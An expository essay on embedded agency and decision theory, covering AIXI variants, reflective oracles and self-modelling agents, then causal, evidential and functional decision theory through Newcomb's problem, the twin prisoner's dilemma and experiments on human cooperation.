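A program can approach the probabilities of AIXI's hypotheses, and of their whole mixture, from below. Choosing an action is harder because it requires comparing expected rewards, which the program can only estimate. The left button may look better after a million steps and the right one after a billion, and the program can't determine when the order is final. To simulate a world with AIXI in it, the program would have to output AIXI's action at some point and continue, without being able to change that action later.

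In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google explain that even a program that may revise its answer many times before settling cannot compute AIXI's exact choices. Such a program can settle on an action whose value is within a small margin of the best, but this is still harder than simulating AIXI's hypotheses.

Adding AIXI to the list of hypotheses does not help, because the longer list changes the mixture, which can change the best action. An agent that uses the new list may therefore behave differently from the one just added, and adding that agent changes the list again. A solution needs a list that already contains the agents that reason with it.

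The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed this problem for game theory in 1993. Their "grain of truth" condition requires an agent to give some probability to the world it is in, including the other agents there. An agent that meets the condition eventually predicts accurately, even if the others are learning too. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes a small case where the condition holds. Two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma forever. Each considers only strategies that cooperate until some round, or until either player defects, and then defect forever. Whatever odds a player gives to these strategies, one of them is a best reply. But this list covers a single game with known rules, whereas AIXI's is supposed to cover every computable world.

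### What people know about themselves

In forum debates about AIXI, critics often say that people face no such barrier, because a person can believe that her brain does her thinking. This is partly right, because if a program could reproduce everything she does, she is no harder to compute than the worlds she thinks about, and she can be described exactly. But the same is true of any ordinary program, which can even obtain and examine its own complete code by a standard construction in computability theory.

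A person could have a description of herself and still be unable to use it to predict what she will do. Suppose the woman had a perfect simulation of her brain and used it to predict what she would order for dinner. Once she saw the answer, she could order something else. A correct prediction would have to allow for her reaction to it, and if she was determined to order something different from whatever it said, no definite prediction could be right.

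People have only rough models of themselves. Wyeth and colleagues point out that people plan their future actions without knowing which strategy they will end up following. AIXI can have rough models of itself too, because its mixture includes worlds that contain computable approximations to AIXI. Nobody has proved that these rough models will become accurate, either for people or for AIXI. The usual theorem does not apply to AIXI's models of itself because it requires one of the hypotheses to be exactly true.

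### One distribution for actions and observations

An obvious way to put AIXI inside its own picture of the world is to have it predict its actions along with everything else. Wyeth and Hutter studied this idea after Wyeth could find no solid formal proof that AIXI fails as an embedded agent. Their "joint AIXI" uses one Solomonoff mixture, M, to predict the whole history of actions and observations as a single sequence. After a history h and an action a, the probability of observation e is

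$$\frac{M(hae)}{M(ha)}.$$

Joint AIXI chooses actions to maximise expected reward under these predictions. Each action increases the weight of the programs that predicted it, so the agent's own choices become evidence about its world. In ordinary AIXI, actions are inputs to each hypothesis and are not evidence of anything.

Wyeth and Hutter tested this predictor on the simplest environment they could find, in which each observation copies the last action. If the actions are 1, 0, 0, 1, the history is 11000011. They call the copied symbols "very easy to predict for a human". Yet for some infinite sequence of actions, M gives the correct observation a probability below some fixed number less than 1 infinitely many times. The result follows from a theorem that Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane published in 2011.

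Ordinary AIXI's mixture does not have this problem because it includes the hypothesis "copy the last action", which has a fixed weight and is always right. M also includes programs that copy the action, but they have to predict the actions too. A program that treats each action as a coin flip and then copies it loses half its probability with every action. Programs that happen to predict the actions better can keep more influence, even if they are useless for predicting the next observation. An adversary who knew M could choose actions that repeatedly gave such programs more influence.

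The bad sequence of actions has to be uncomputable. If a program could list the actions, another program could list the whole history, and M's predictions would converge to the correct ones, as they do on every computable sequence. Wyeth and Hutter had reason to consider uncomputable actions, because joint AIXI is not computable and might produce them.

A small change to M, called normalisation, solves the problem. Because some programs get stuck, M's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. Normalisation divides each probability by their sum. If M assigns 60% to the correct copy and 0.1% to the wrong symbol, with 39.9% missing, the correct copy's probability becomes 60/60.1, or about 99.8%. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised predictor eventually learns any deterministic environment that a program can simulate, whatever the actions are.

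On the bad sequence, the original M therefore errs by repeatedly assigning a substantial probability to there being no next symbol, not by predicting the wrong one. A person would take for granted that another symbol was coming. Normalising, which takes one division, builds this assumption into the predictor and so removes the human advantage in this example. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

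The theorem also lets an adversary choose the actions, whereas joint AIXI would choose its own. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, the copied symbol is also the reward, so the best policy is to always choose 1. If joint AIXI settled on that policy, its history would be computable and M would learn the pattern. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever produce a bad sequence, or whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments.

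### Oracles that may answer at random

Two agents that try to predict each other can run into a contradiction. In matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin. The first player wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. If both could predict each other exactly and always played the best reply, the first would show the same side as the second and the second would show the opposite side from the first, which is impossible. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to *The Princess Bride*, in which Vizzini tries to work out which cup Westley has poisoned by considering what Westley thinks Vizzini will think. Game theory's usual solution is for both players to choose at random.

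In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano used randomness in a similar way in their "reflective oracle". An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it could not compute itself. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "is the probability that program T outputs 1 greater than p?", even when T consults the same oracle.

Suppose a program queries a reflective oracle about whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be wrong. But the oracle may answer at random when the true probability equals the threshold in the query, which here is one half. If it returns yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the probability is exactly one half and the random answer is allowed.

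Also in 2015, Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Taylor used this oracle to define reflective AIXI. Its hypotheses are worlds that a program with access to the oracle can simulate. Reflective AIXI is itself such a program, so its hypotheses include worlds that contain exact copies of it.

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that a program can approximate at least one with guesses that converge to the right values, though the program cannot determine how close its current guesses are. The oracle does not solve the halting problem. If a program never produces an output, the oracle can still assign probabilities to its output, as long as the oracle's answers stay consistent. Wyeth and Hutter regard reflective AIXI as an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, partly because nobody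 has proved that a program can approximate the original AIXI this well.

Wyeth and colleagues filled gaps in the 2016 proof and worked out how such agents behave together. Agents that know the rules of a repeated game eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies, players who care mainly about the next reward eventually choose roughly at random. If the agents don't know the rules, or even that other players exist, they need to explore more. In one method that works, each agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current weight, follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again.

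### Learning one's own habits

In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed an alternative to AIXI's full planning. Their agent, Self-AIXI, does not know its own policy and learns about that policy from its past actions, much as it learns about its environment. It predicts how it will probably behave later and picks the best next action given that prediction.

Predicting its own actions can gradually replace planning for an agent. At first, Self-AIXI improves only its next action. As its record fills with improved actions, it learns to expect them in future too, so choosing one more good action amounts to planning two steps ahead. Repeating this extends the plan further. Wyeth and colleagues think the method resembles human planning.

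Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's, but only under assumptions they had not shown to be achievable. One was that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers, which reflective oracles can satisfy. Another was that trying an unusual action does not make the agent's predicted later behaviour fall much further short of the best it could do. They had conjectured that this holds for all reasonable sets of hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues disproved the conjecture with a counterexample that uses the standard Solomonoff weights and is based on the kind of prior that makes an agent expect disaster if it deviates from its habits.

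Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, avoided the second assumption by having the agent occasionally act at random. With suitable settings, Self-AIXI's performance then eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible. They proved the same for a new agent that predicts only its future rewards, without modelling the environment. Both results still require the agent's hypotheses to include the truth about an agent like itself, so they rely on something like a reflective oracle.

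Acting at random is dangerous in a world that contains things, such as anvils, that can destroy the agent. Meulemans and colleagues point out that an agent can meet this kind of optimality standard by disabling itself, because every policy is equally good once its actions have no effect. The theorems therefore do not show that the agent stays safe while it learns.

Self-AIXI has a model of itself, but it keeps its beliefs about its policy separate from its beliefs about the environment. So if it discovers that it tends to press the left button, it learns nothing about what a twin in the next room will press.

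### One program for the agent and its world

Meulemans and colleagues removed this separation. Each of their agent's hypotheses is a "universe", a single program that generates both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent considers an action, updates its beliefs as if it had seen itself take that action, and predicts what would follow. If another agent runs the same code, as in a prisoner's dilemma against a twin, the first agent's choice is evidence about what the other will do.

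The Solomonoff weights favour universes of this kind. Suppose that an agent's program takes 1,000 bits. A universe with two copies needs that code once, plus a short instruction to run it twice. A universe with the same agent and one particular unrelated agent of equal length needs about 1,000 bits more. The universe with copies therefore starts with nearly $2^{1000}$ times as much weight. (There are also vastly more possible unrelated agents, so this does not make a copy likely in advance.)

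For the agent to be part of its own hypotheses, some of those programs have to consult the agent's predictions, which are themselves an average over all the programs. Meulemans and colleagues proved that a consistent set of predictions exists. They call it a reflective universal inductor, and it comes with an oracle that answers questions about its own predictions. They also showed that reflective oracles can do the same job, but each method has its costs:

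- With a reflective oracle, agents can plan over an unlimited future and start from different priors. However, programs that get stuck can affect the predictions in arbitrary ways.
- The new inductor ignores programs that get stuck, as Solomonoff induction does. However, all agents must share one prior, and each can consult the oracle only a limited number of times per action, so it can only approximate the best plan over a limited number of steps.

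Both methods require every agent in the world to use the same uncomputable oracle. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that this oracle in effect makes the agents' predictions about one another consistent before they meet. Strangers who meet in real life have no shared oracle, and finding a theory that doesn't need one remains an open problem.

Treating one's own actions as evidence can also make bad beliefs harder to correct. Ordinary AIXI may avoid an action forever because it expects it to cause a disaster. The embedded version can also avoid an action because taking it would be evidence that it lives in a bad universe.

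### Limited computing power and self-improvement

Reflective AIXI and its relatives can represent their own decision procedures exactly, but they use unlimited computing power. They therefore have no obvious use for the faster chip or better algorithm that a real agent might want. Wyeth and Hutter call this a serious limitation of reflective AIXI and say it is unclear how the agent would treat repeated self-improvement. Meulemans and colleagues also leave open how an embedded agent could safely change its own algorithm or goals.

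Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, started from the limits of real hardware. They first let the environment rewrite the agent's code and memory while an outside computer of unlimited power ran the code. No agent can do as well as every other agent in all such environments, because for any agent there is an environment that detects its code, always gives it zero reward, and gives every other agent full reward.

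They then removed the outside computer. In their final version the agent is a pattern of bits in the world, and the world's own laws determine how those bits change. Let $\pi_t$ be the contents of the agent's part of the world at time t. The value of a history is

$$V(\pi_{1:t-1}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{1:t-1})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr],$$

where ρ gives the probabilities of what the world does next, u scores the history so far, and $\gamma_t$ sets how much each moment counts. The best agent is the starting pattern $\pi_1$, up to some maximum length, with the highest value. The formula has no separate term for actions, because anything the agent does is just another change in the world.

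Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life. Suppose the score is 1 while a certain pattern of cells, the agent's "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders can drift in from outside and destroy it. The best starting pattern is the one whose heart is expected to last longest, and it might need to detect gliders and avoid them. It could also move, grow or rebuild the machinery that runs it. AIXI and AIXItl can neither predict nor control such changes.

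This definition covers death, limited computing power and self-improvement, and it avoids the puzzles about self-prediction. It scores each starting pattern by its results, whether or not the pattern contains a model of itself. But it doesn't explain how a good agent would reason. The designer makes the real choice before the agent starts running, and would need to know ρ, which amounts to knowing how the universe works. Wyeth and Hutter think that the definition assumes so little that it may not be a useful theory of intelligence.

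People improve their own thinking without solving any of these equations. Someone who knows that she forgets names can start writing them down, which requires only a rough idea of how her memory fails. A program can similarly save results it would otherwise have to recalculate. Such changes can help even without an exact model of the person or program, though there is no guarantee that they are the best ones available.

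## The prisoner's dilemma against a twin

AIXI has no exact model of itself among its hypotheses, but simpler agents can know that they are facing a copy of themselves. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects. Two CDT agents who know they are copies each earn a thousandth of what two cooperators would. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether this counts against the theory.

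Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe an agent and her twin in separate rooms. They can't communicate, and both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. Each can cooperate or defect. The agent cares only about her own winnings, which are as follows:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

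Nothing she does in her room affects her twin. An agent who follows CDT therefore gives some probability p to the twin cooperating and uses the same p to evaluate both of her options:

$$\text{defect: } 1{,}001{,}000\,p + 1{,}000\,(1-p) = 1{,}000{,}000\,p + 1{,}000$$

$$\text{cooperate: } 1{,}000{,}000\,p$$

Defecting pays $1,000 more than cooperating whatever p is, so it is the dominant action. The twin reasons the same way, and each gets $1,000.

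Even if an agent has no false beliefs and is certain that her twin will do whatever she does, under CDT she holds the twin's act fixed when she imagines changing her own. In a 2014 blog post, *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, Nate Soares argued that this is the theory's mistake, because it leaves out a logical connection between the two acts.

One reader of the post suggested repairing CDT by first crossing out the outcomes where the copies act differently, which would leave only the $1,000,000 and the $1,000. Others answered that somebody has to specify which outcomes to cross out, and that a mismatch is often unlikely rather than impossible. Also, if both copies are deterministic programs, only one outcome is possible, so an agent that crossed out every impossible outcome would have nothing left to choose between. The repair therefore needs a theory of which impossible outcomes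 an agent should still consider.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a closely related puzzle, which the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous. In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, Nozick (1969) asks the reader to imagine a being that, as far as the reader knows, has always predicted the reader's choices correctly. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The reader can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). The being has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and left it empty otherwise.

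Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, whatever they already contain. Yet nearly everyone who takes one box finds a million dollars in it. Nozick presented this as a conflict between maximising expected utility and never choosing a dominated action, two principles that both seem sound.

Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the two puzzles are the same. In each, a person can take or leave $1,000, and may also get a million dollars that nothing she does now can affect. In Newcomb's problem, the million depends on a prediction of her choice, but the prediction doesn't have to come before the choice, and nobody has to believe it. Any process will do if its result is evidence about her choice, such as putting a replica of her in the same situation and seeing what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer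 or, less reliably, just another prisoner. The prisoner's dilemma is then two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner, in which defecting means taking the $1,000.

Lewis would have defected even if the players were certain to decide alike. He also thought that prisoner's dilemmas were "deplorably common in real life", so nobody could dismiss Newcomb's problem as science fiction.

Douglas Hofstadter reached the opposite conclusion in his *Scientific American* column in 1983. His players were equally rational and knew it, though they were not copies of each other. He argued that if the dilemma has one rational answer, all of them will find it, so they will all cooperate or all defect. Each does better if all cooperate, so he concluded that cooperating must be the rational answer. He called this reasoning "superrationality".

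The first half of this argument doesn't favour cooperation, because if defecting is the rational answer, equally rational players will all find it. Hofstadter also needs the claim that each player should choose as if choosing for everyone, which a causalist denies. Lawrence Davis had made a similar case in 1977. Lewis pointed out in a footnote that partners can also be alike because they share irrational habits.

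### How reliable the match has to be

Evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Let q be the probability that the twin does the same as the agent. Cooperating then has an expected value of 1,000,000q. Defecting brings $1,000 for certain, plus a million if the twin fails to match. EDT therefore recommends cooperating when

$$1{,}000{,}000\,q > 1{,}000 + 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-q),$$

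which is true when q is above 0.5005.

Lewis derived the same threshold in a slightly more general form, which allows a match to be more likely after one act than after the other. The average of the two probabilities must then exceed 0.5005, so the twin only has to be 0.1 percentage points more likely to cooperate if the agent cooperates than if she defects. At q = 0.51, cooperating has an expected value of $510,000 and defecting $491,000.

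The threshold is this low because defecting adds only $1,000. If defecting added $500,000 whatever the twin did, q would have to exceed 0.75. CDT recommends defecting regardless of q, since defecting is always better by the same amount.

### Setting the output of a shared procedure

An agent who follows EDT gets the million, but critics say she does so for a bad reason. In one example, smoking is harmless, but a lesion both makes people love smoking and usually gives them a fatal cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. Smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, so under EDT she refrains. She gives up $1,000 without making cancer any less likely. Some defenders of EDT reply that she can already learn about the lesion from her cravings, so smoking gives her no further evidence. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, versions of EDT that rely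 on this reply also recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Under their alternative, functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. They compare the twins to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both add 6288 and 1048, both will show 7336, although neither affects the other. An agent who imagines her procedure producing "defect" should therefore imagine that her twin's procedure produces it too.

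The three rules differ in what they change in the agent's model of the world:

$$\text{EDT: } \max_a\, E[V \mid \text{Act} = a]$$

$$\text{CDT: } \max_a\, E[V \mid do(\text{Act} = a)]$$

$$\text{FDT: } \max_a\, E[V \mid do(F = a)]$$

Here V is the agent's payoff, Act is what she physically does, and F is the output of her decision procedure on its current inputs. The symbol do means setting a variable to a value, recalculating everything that depends on it, and leaving everything else unchanged. The twin's act depends on F but not on Act, so setting F to "cooperate" gives $1,000,000 and setting it to "defect" gives $1,000. In the smoking case, the lesion does not depend on F, so an agent following FDT smokes.

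*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out that an FDT agent defects against an opponent that does not share its procedure, such as a CDT agent. If the players' decisions are only 80% correlated, an FDT agent that cooperates expects its opponent to cooperate 80% of the time. With the payoffs above, cooperating is then worth $800,000. If the correlation is the same for defecting, defecting is worth $201,000.

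To get this result, FDT has to assume that an agent can reason about what would follow from something logically impossible. If her procedure in fact produces "cooperate" on these inputs, it does so by logical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336. To evaluate defecting, she has to ask what would follow if it produced "defect" instead. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning, and call this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. They reply that mathematicians cope well enough when they ask what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, which is encouraging but doesn't give a program a method to follow.

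The agent also needs a map of which things depend on her procedure, and the formula above assumes she has one. Scientists can discover what causes what by experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares know of no comparable method for logical dependence. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) illustrates the problem with an agent who chooses a whole policy instead of a single act. In an ordinary causal model, her policy still has no effect on her twin's, so she still defects. To cooperate, she needs a model in which the twin's policy follows logically from her own, and the paper concludes that this would require something like a formal theory of logical causality.

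Such a map is easy to draw for exact copies with identical inputs, but it is unclear whether two people who merely think alike run the same procedure.

Leslie (1991) had argued for a similar kind of influence without any formal theory. He imagined a universe in which his exact double lives in the other half. If he wanted a bird killed over there, he would only need to throw a stone in his own half, because the double would throw one too. He called this "quasi-causing" and wrote that it guarantees results just as well as true causation. A causalist can agree that the double will throw a stone and still deny that Leslie has any influence over it.

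### The argument from riches

One-boxers taunt two-boxers with the question "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis answered that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. The opaque box was already empty when they chose, so they took all the money there was. The riches, he wrote, "were reserved for the irrational". In 1999, the philosopher James Joyce similarly argued that a CDT agent makes the best of the situation she is in.

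The same reply works for the twins. If both twins defect, each gets $1,000 and would have got nothing by cooperating alone. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000 and would have got $1,001,000 by defecting alone.

Lewis did not think that this reply would convert anyone, and he called the dispute "a standoff". He concluded that the two sides could not even agree that a good enough predictor can make irrational people rich. A predictor can announce a reward for the choice that is irrational under CDT, as happens in Newcomb's problem. But if it announced a reward for whichever choice is irrational under EDT, making that choice would be excellent news. The choice would then be rational under EDT, which contradicts the announcement. A one-boxer can therefore consistently deny that anyone gets rich by being irrational, unless the reward is a surprise.

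The complaint about rewarding irrationality seems weaker in the twin dilemma than in Newcomb's problem, because no predictor has a policy of rewarding anyone. Whether the agent can get a million depends on another player, who faces the same payoffs and reasons exactly as she does. Still, a causalist can say that only cooperators meet cooperative opponents, and that nobody chooses her opponent's act.

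If a CDT agent could act before the copying, she would bind herself to cooperate, and even pay to do so, because her commitment would cause the copy to cooperate as well. If she hasn't bound herself by the time the copy exists, she defects. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a theory of rational choice should not advise people to stop using it. Causalists see no inconsistency, since only the early commitment affects what the copy does.

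### Equal opportunities

In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), Ian Wells supported the causalist reply with a variant of Newcomb's problem. An observer puts the million in the opaque box for people with blue eyes and leaves the box empty for everybody else. Suppose blue-eyed people tend to take one box and others tend to take both. The one-boxers end up much richer, but only because of their eyes. Each of them would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Wells argued that if Newcomb's predictor works from a brain scan, then one-boxers are rich because they have the right kind of brain.

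The comparison is imperfect because thinking cannot change a person's eye colour, whereas the property the scan detects is presumably connected with how she will reason about the boxes. The connection is even closer for exact twins, because the twin's act comes from the same reasoning. Wells would say that her opportunities are still outside her control, which is true in the causal sense of control.

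Causalists have also looked for cases in which evidentialists end up poorer. Frank Arntzenius proposed one in 2008. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before Mary bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win her bet. If she will win, betting on the Red Sox pays $2 instead of $1, and if she will lose, it loses $1 instead of $2. If she follows EDT, she therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and loses an average of 70 cents a game. A CDT agent bets on the Yankees and gains an average of 70 cents.

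An evidentialist can reply that this comparison is unfair. Among people told they will win, those who bet on the Red Sox earn more, and the same is true among those told they will lose. Causalists do better overall because they hear good news nine times as often. Causalists defend themselves in much the same way in Newcomb's problem. Wells, who sides with the causalists, also considers Arntzenius's argument unsound.

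He designed another case to give everyone the same opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. The agent can take the box for free or, pointlessly, pay $3,000 for it. A predictor then guesses whether she will pay and sets a light:

- If the box holds the cheque and the predictor expects her to take it for free, the light is on.
- If the box holds the bill and the predictor expects her to pay, the light is off.
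- In the other two cases, a coin toss sets the light.

She can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it. We assume the predictor is perfect. The table gives the average result that an evidentialist expects after looking.

| Light | If she pays $3,000 | If she takes the box for free |
|---|---|---|
| On | $3,000 gain | $2,667 gain |
| Off | $3,667 loss | $4,000 loss |

If the light is on and an evidentialist pays, the predictor expected her to pay. The box can't hold the bill, because the light would then be off, so it holds the cheque and she gains $3,000. Paying looks better to her whether the light is on or off, so if she looks, she will pay and lose $2,000 on average. She can foresee this at the start, so she spends $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A causalist looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000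 on average.

Arif Ahmed, the best-known defender of evidential decision theory (EDT), replied in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* that Wells had not described a decision problem in which his claim is true. Ahmed argued that the example could describe any of four problems, and that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each of them.

Even if Wells is right about his example, the example doesn't show that defecting against a twin is rational. By his own principle, people's winnings are evidence about their rationality only when they had equal opportunities, so the million that cooperating twins get wouldn't show whether cooperating is rational.

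### Paying for a box that is probably empty

The usual causalist defence of CDT, that its followers never had a chance of the million, does not help an agent who could have walked away without losing anything. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe such a case in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer can buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time.

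Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing $3, so he loses 25 cents on average. But under CDT, he uses the probabilities he had before considering his own choice. The seller left at most one box empty, so the two boxes' probabilities of containing money add up to at least 1. At least one box therefore has a probability of 50% or more and seems to be worth at least $1.50. He buys that box, but once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

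In a second version, the seller offers on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale if the buyer pays 20 cents. A CDT buyer knows on Monday that he would otherwise buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

The seller doesn't have to predict very well. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the box instead of $3 and still make a profit. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that most people are at least this predictable in some settings. One online rock-paper-scissors program won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

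In *More troublesome sequential choices*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz disputed the reading of CDT behind this result. On his reading, the buyer can rationally choose an option only if it looks best at the time of choosing, given his own leanings. When he leans towards one box, the other looks better, so he can't rationally settle on either and should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how he will break the tie, the buyer profits on average and does better than an evidentialist, who buys nothing. If she can foresee it, no choice is stable, and Schwarz thought CDT might then have nothing to recommend.

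This reply works for a buyer with a source of randomness that the seller can't predict, but less well for a deterministic program whose code the seller has read. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case "devastating" for orthodox CDT, and it does seem more serious than Newcomb's problem. But they also mention a version of CDT that considers several probability distributions and judges each option by the one under which it does worst. A causalist who adopts this version avoids the seller's trap by buying no box, and still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They would also defect against a twin, because defecting is better under every distribution.

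EDT has a costly case of its own. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows the truth sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if exactly one of these is true:

- There are no termites, and she will pay.
- There are termites, and she will not pay.

Once she has the letter, paying would be good news, because it would mean that the house has no termites. Under EDT, she should therefore pay, although the money does nothing about termites. Anyone who can predict her can collect $1,000 from her whenever her house is fine. Agents following CDT or FDT refuse to pay.

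### What makes a test fair

No decision rule wins everywhere, because somebody can always reward or punish people for the rule they use. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. This rule does very well when a predictor pays only those who follow it, but that is no reason to adopt it. They count a problem as fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem, not on the reasoning that led her there. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard, because anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, whatever their reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares have not found an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

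They admit the definition is incomplete. Suppose a game punishes anyone who acts like a copy of Fiona, an agent who follows FDT. Fiona always loses, while other agents may win. The outcome depends only on behaviour, but the game seems unfair to her. The natural correction is to have each agent play against a copy of itself, though nobody has a general method for making this correction.

The twin dilemma has the same difficulty. If every agent plays its own twin, FDT agents get $1,000,000 and CDT agents get $1,000. If instead every agent plays the same copy of Fiona, an FDT agent who cooperates because she believes she is facing her twin, Fiona gets $1,000,000 and a CDT agent defects and gets $1,001,000. Whether the test favours FDT depends on whether "the same problem" means a game against the same opponent or a game against oneself.

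In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow presents the disagreement as a conversation between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer, who have played Newcomb's problem against a predictor that is right 90% of the time. Erica thinks it is fair to compare people who have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. Over many rounds, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers average $101,000, so she concludes that two-boxing is irrational.

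Chloe also wants to equalise the contents of the boxes, and by that test two-boxing earns $1,000 more on average in both sets of rounds. In the rounds that two-boxers face, the million is there only 10% of the time, so they average $101,000, while one-boxing would average $100,000. In the rounds that one-boxers face, they average $900,000, while two-boxing would average $901,000.

The first version of this test that Gallow's Chloe proposes fails in another game. A predictor that is right 80% of the time hides $100 behind whichever of two doors it expects the player not to choose. A player who always chooses the black door averages $20, and the white door would have averaged $80 in those same rounds. The reverse is true for a player who always chooses white, so both choices fail the test, although the player has to make one. Chloe then develops a better version, which judges rationality by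 how much wealth a person creates rather than how much she ends up with.

Each criterion is reasonable, but neither can settle the argument without begging the question. Erica's lets the twin's act vary with the agent's and Chloe's holds it fixed, which is what they disagreed about. But Erica's comparison is more useful for someone programming an agent that will meet its own copies. The programmer's choice of rule causes both copies to act as they do, so even a causalist would install a rule that cooperates.

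### Rules that people and programs share

Both sides accept that twins who cooperate get $1,000,000 each and twins who defect get $1,000 each. They disagree about whether the larger sum shows that cooperating was rational. Neither point gives people an advantage over machines, because CDT, EDT and FDT are rules for choosing that a person or a program can try to follow. Lewis would have defected against an exact replica of himself, whereas a program can cooperate with its copy by checking that their code is identical.

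EDT has an exact mathematical definition and recommends cooperating with a twin, so a person who cooperates and earns more than a CDT agent has not beaten every formal rule. The comparison also usually assumes that the person is playing against an exact copy. Programmers can copy a program exactly and run both copies on the same inputs, but nobody has done this with a person. Someone who cooperates in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma is normally playing a stranger, and may cooperate out of kindness or habit without thinking about a twin.

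## Whether people, programs and language models cooperate with a copy

People have no exact copies to play against, so the evidence about them comes from games against friends and strangers and from surveys about imaginary cases. Researchers have also studied programs and language models, which can play against exact copies of themselves.

### Twenty friends and a letter

Hofstadter (1985) describes in *Metamagical Themas* how he tested his idea of superrationality in 1983. He wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose either C (cooperate) or D (defect) as their move against all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each and two defectors got $1 each. If only one defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. *Scientific American* paid the winnings. Each player would get $57 if all twenty cooperated and $19 if all defected.

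The letter told the friends not to consult anyone and to aim only to get as much money as possible for themselves. It also said they were all about equally bright. Hofstadter expected most of them to see that they would all reason alike, and therefore to cooperate.

Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector got $43 and each cooperator $15. Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the problem because he wanted to cooperate, but he decided that his choice couldn't affect anyone else's. Robert Axelrod, whose work showed that cooperation does well when the game is repeated, defected without regret.

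The cooperators disappointed Hofstadter too, because none of them gave his argument as a reason. Chris Morgan decided by tossing a coin. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said, in effect, that he would rather be swindled than swindle someone else. Charles Brenner did not want an international journal to record him as a defector.

Scott Buresh assumed that the others were like him. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, so he predicted six or seven cooperators. The prediction was right, but he used it to calculate that defecting would pay about three times as much as cooperating, and he defected. He used his similarity to the others to predict their choices, which a causalist can accept, but he did not treat it as a reason to cooperate.

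This was a small, informal trial with people Hofstadter had picked himself. Still, they were thoughtful and had time to consider the problem, and most of them did what causal decision theory (CDT) recommends.

### Cooperation with strangers

People cooperate more often in some other experiments. *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016) compared four games that differed only in how much two players earned if both cooperated. Each participant played one game, once. The share who cooperated rose from 23% in the game with the lowest reward to 60% in the game with the highest.

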